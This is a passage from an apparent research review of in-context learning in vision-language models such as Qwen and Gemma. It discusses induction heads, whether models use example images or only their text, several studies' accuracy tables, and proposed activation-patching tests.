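The evidence from a full-sized model is weaker. When Qwen2.5-VL-3B had to choose between two labels for a new image, removing its top five induction heads lowered accuracy from 74% to 58%. The test had only 50 questions, so this is a difference of eight answers. Huang and colleagues also report no comparison with removing random heads. They found that seven of the model's top ten previous-token heads were among the top 20 in the text-only model it was built from. With 576 heads, fewer than one would be expected by chance, so the model probably inherited much of this circuit.

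### Why image examples help less than text examples

Wang and Li (2026), in *Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?*, gave models the same problems as pictures and as text. Each problem contained a group of objects with one outlier, and the examples showed whether to name the outlier's colour or its shape. Accuracy was:

| Model | No examples, text | No examples, pictures | Four examples, text | Four examples, pictures |
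|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38.8% | 45.2% | 88.4% | 63.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 50.0% | 43.6% | 80.5% | 76.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49.4% | 44.6% | 91.4% | 72.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 50.0% | 48.0% | 89.7% | 78.8% |

Wang and Li divide the process into constructing the rule from the examples and transferring it to the new image. In the middle layers, the example answers attended strongly to the outlier in their own pictures, even when the model's final answer was wrong. The last token barely attended to the example answers or those outliers until later layers, by which point the answers' attention had become diffuse again. They conclude that models construct the rule but fail to transfer it reliably.

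This timing is weak evidence of a failure. In Gao and Gao's text circuit, too, label tokens received class information in the middle layers and passed it to the last token in the upper layers. Information that a token has received also stays in its hidden state after its attention shifts elsewhere.

The interventions are also inconclusive. When Wang and Li spread attention evenly over image tokens, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 69.1% to 45.4%, about its level without examples. But as they describe it, the change was not limited to the example images, so the model may also have failed to locate the outlier in the new image. Gemma-3-27B's accuracy fell to 0%, far below its 48.0% without examples, which suggests a more general breakdown.

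Their remedy strengthens the last token's late attention to the parts of the example images that the answers had attended to earlier. With four examples, it raised accuracy on the outlier task by at most 1.1 points. *Watch and Learn* (Shabtay, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) tested the remedy on Qwen3-VL-8B and found that average accuracy over 11 tasks was 62.3% both with and without it.

The outlier task may partly explain this result. If the example answers are "green" and "red", they are enough to show that the answer should be a colour, whatever the pictures show. More attention to the pictures would then add little, and the pictures might even do harm through cross-image leakage. Replacing the example pictures with blank images would show whether the model needs them for this task.

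Another study places the fault earlier in the network. Rostami (2026), in *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?*, found that Qwen2-VL-2B classified 94% of images correctly without examples but only 38% after 64 correctly labelled ones. Training a small add-on in the projector and the early and middle layers fixed such collapses, while training one of equal size in the late layers did not. This is evidence about where a repair works, but it doesn't prove that the fault lies there, because early changes can compensate for problems in later layers. Rostami also found that some models kept their accuracy when given many examples but could not learn a new rule from them, so stable accuracy is not a sign of learning.

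### Do models use the example images?

Several studies conclude that models mostly use the text of the examples. In *What do vision-language models see in the context?*, Dos Santos, Colombini and Avila (2025) tested seven captioning models and replaced the example images with black ones while keeping their captions. Most models did about as well as with the original images. They also cite two 2024 studies in which removing example images hurt performance little but corrupting the text hurt it a lot.

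In captioning, however, the model can easily ignore the example images. The researchers chose examples whose images resembled the new one, so the captions alone were useful. The model can also describe a picture without any examples.

Shabtay and colleagues found evidence for both sides in a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B. On two tasks, replacing a specific instruction with "look at the demonstrations" cut accuracy from 78.3% to 44.8%, so the model had relied heavily on the instruction's wording. But it scored close to 100% when it first transcribed the images into text, so it could both read the images and learn the rule.

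On five tasks with four examples and the general instruction, the model scored 66.6%. Shuffling the images among the examples lowered this by 30.5 points, and shuffling the answers lowered it by 30.9. The drops are similar, as expected, since both changes produce the same kind of wrong pairs. Their size shows that the model used the images, because shuffling would have little effect on a model that relied only on the answers.

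Training affects how much a model relies on worked examples. Shabtay and colleagues trained the same model on examples with a hidden rule, which raised its accuracy with four examples to 88.6%. When the training prompts stated the rule, accuracy reached only 78.9%, and the model attended less to example images in the middle and late layers than it had before training.

*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that example images matter. The researchers edited pictures to contradict training priors, such as by giving a peacock three legs, and asked models about counts, colours, shapes, directions and positions. Without examples, models often gave the usual answer, such as "2" for the number of legs on the peacock.

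Worked examples seem to teach more than the format of the answer, since learning the format should help equally with ordinary and edited pictures. Sixteen examples raised Qwen3-VL-235B's accuracy by 27.2 points on edited pictures and 2.9 on ordinary ones. Ordinary pictures left less room for improvement, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the 32B model started at 86.9% on ordinary pictures and lost 1.6 points, while it gained 15.1 on edited ones.

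Wang and colleagues also gave the 32B model blank example images of the same size, with the questions and answers unchanged:

| Examples | Counting | Colour | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 80.3% | 86.4% |
| 16 with their images | 54.4% | 92.2% | 94.5% |
| 16 with blank images | 28.4% | 76.2% | 81.5% |

The text and format of the examples can't explain these gains. Blank images may also mislead the model because identical pictures come with different answers, which would explain why accuracy fell below the level without examples. On counting, examples with simple drawn shapes instead of animals raised accuracy to 43.5%, about half of the full gain. Much of the benefit therefore came from examples of counting visible objects, even in quite different pictures.

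Model size also matters. On simpler pictures, 32 examples with shuffled answers lowered the 235B model's score from 81.1% to 57.5% but barely changed the 2B model's (63.7% to 63.4%), so some of the older findings may reflect smaller or weaker models. Examples also did not reliably help the 32B model count between 8 and 16 shapes, so they seem to bring out an ability more than create one.

The dispute is therefore mostly about when models use example images. Models can ignore the images when the text is enough to answer the question, but at least some recent models use them when the answer depends on how image and text are paired.

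### What this means for a single route

The text circuit suggests that the familiar route extends to prompts where the new item only needs an earlier label. The example's content would collect in its label, and the last token would read it there. The new item's content is also needed to select the label, so two streams would meet at the last token, much as the two routes do for interleaved matching prompts. This remains an inference for photographs, because no study described here has blocked the links from example images to their answers in a full-sized multimodal model.

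A rule may instead change what information the model takes from the new image. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, examples shifted the answer's attention away from image tokens associated with "peacock" and towards those associated with legs. With no examples in the prompt, hiding the tokens associated with the animal's identity raised the 32B model's counting accuracy from 32.1% to 46.3%, while hiding the same number of random tokens lowered it to 28.2%. The identity tokens therefore contributed to the errors, but the experiment does not show how the examples reduced their influence.

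Activation patching could show whether the examples act through the new image's tokens. A researcher could copy the hidden states of the three-legged peacock's image tokens from a run with 16 examples into a run with none. If the answer changed from 2 to 3, the examples would have acted through those tokens. If it stayed at 2, they probably acted on the text after the image or on the last token, and the researcher could next test each of these by blocking its attention to the example answers.
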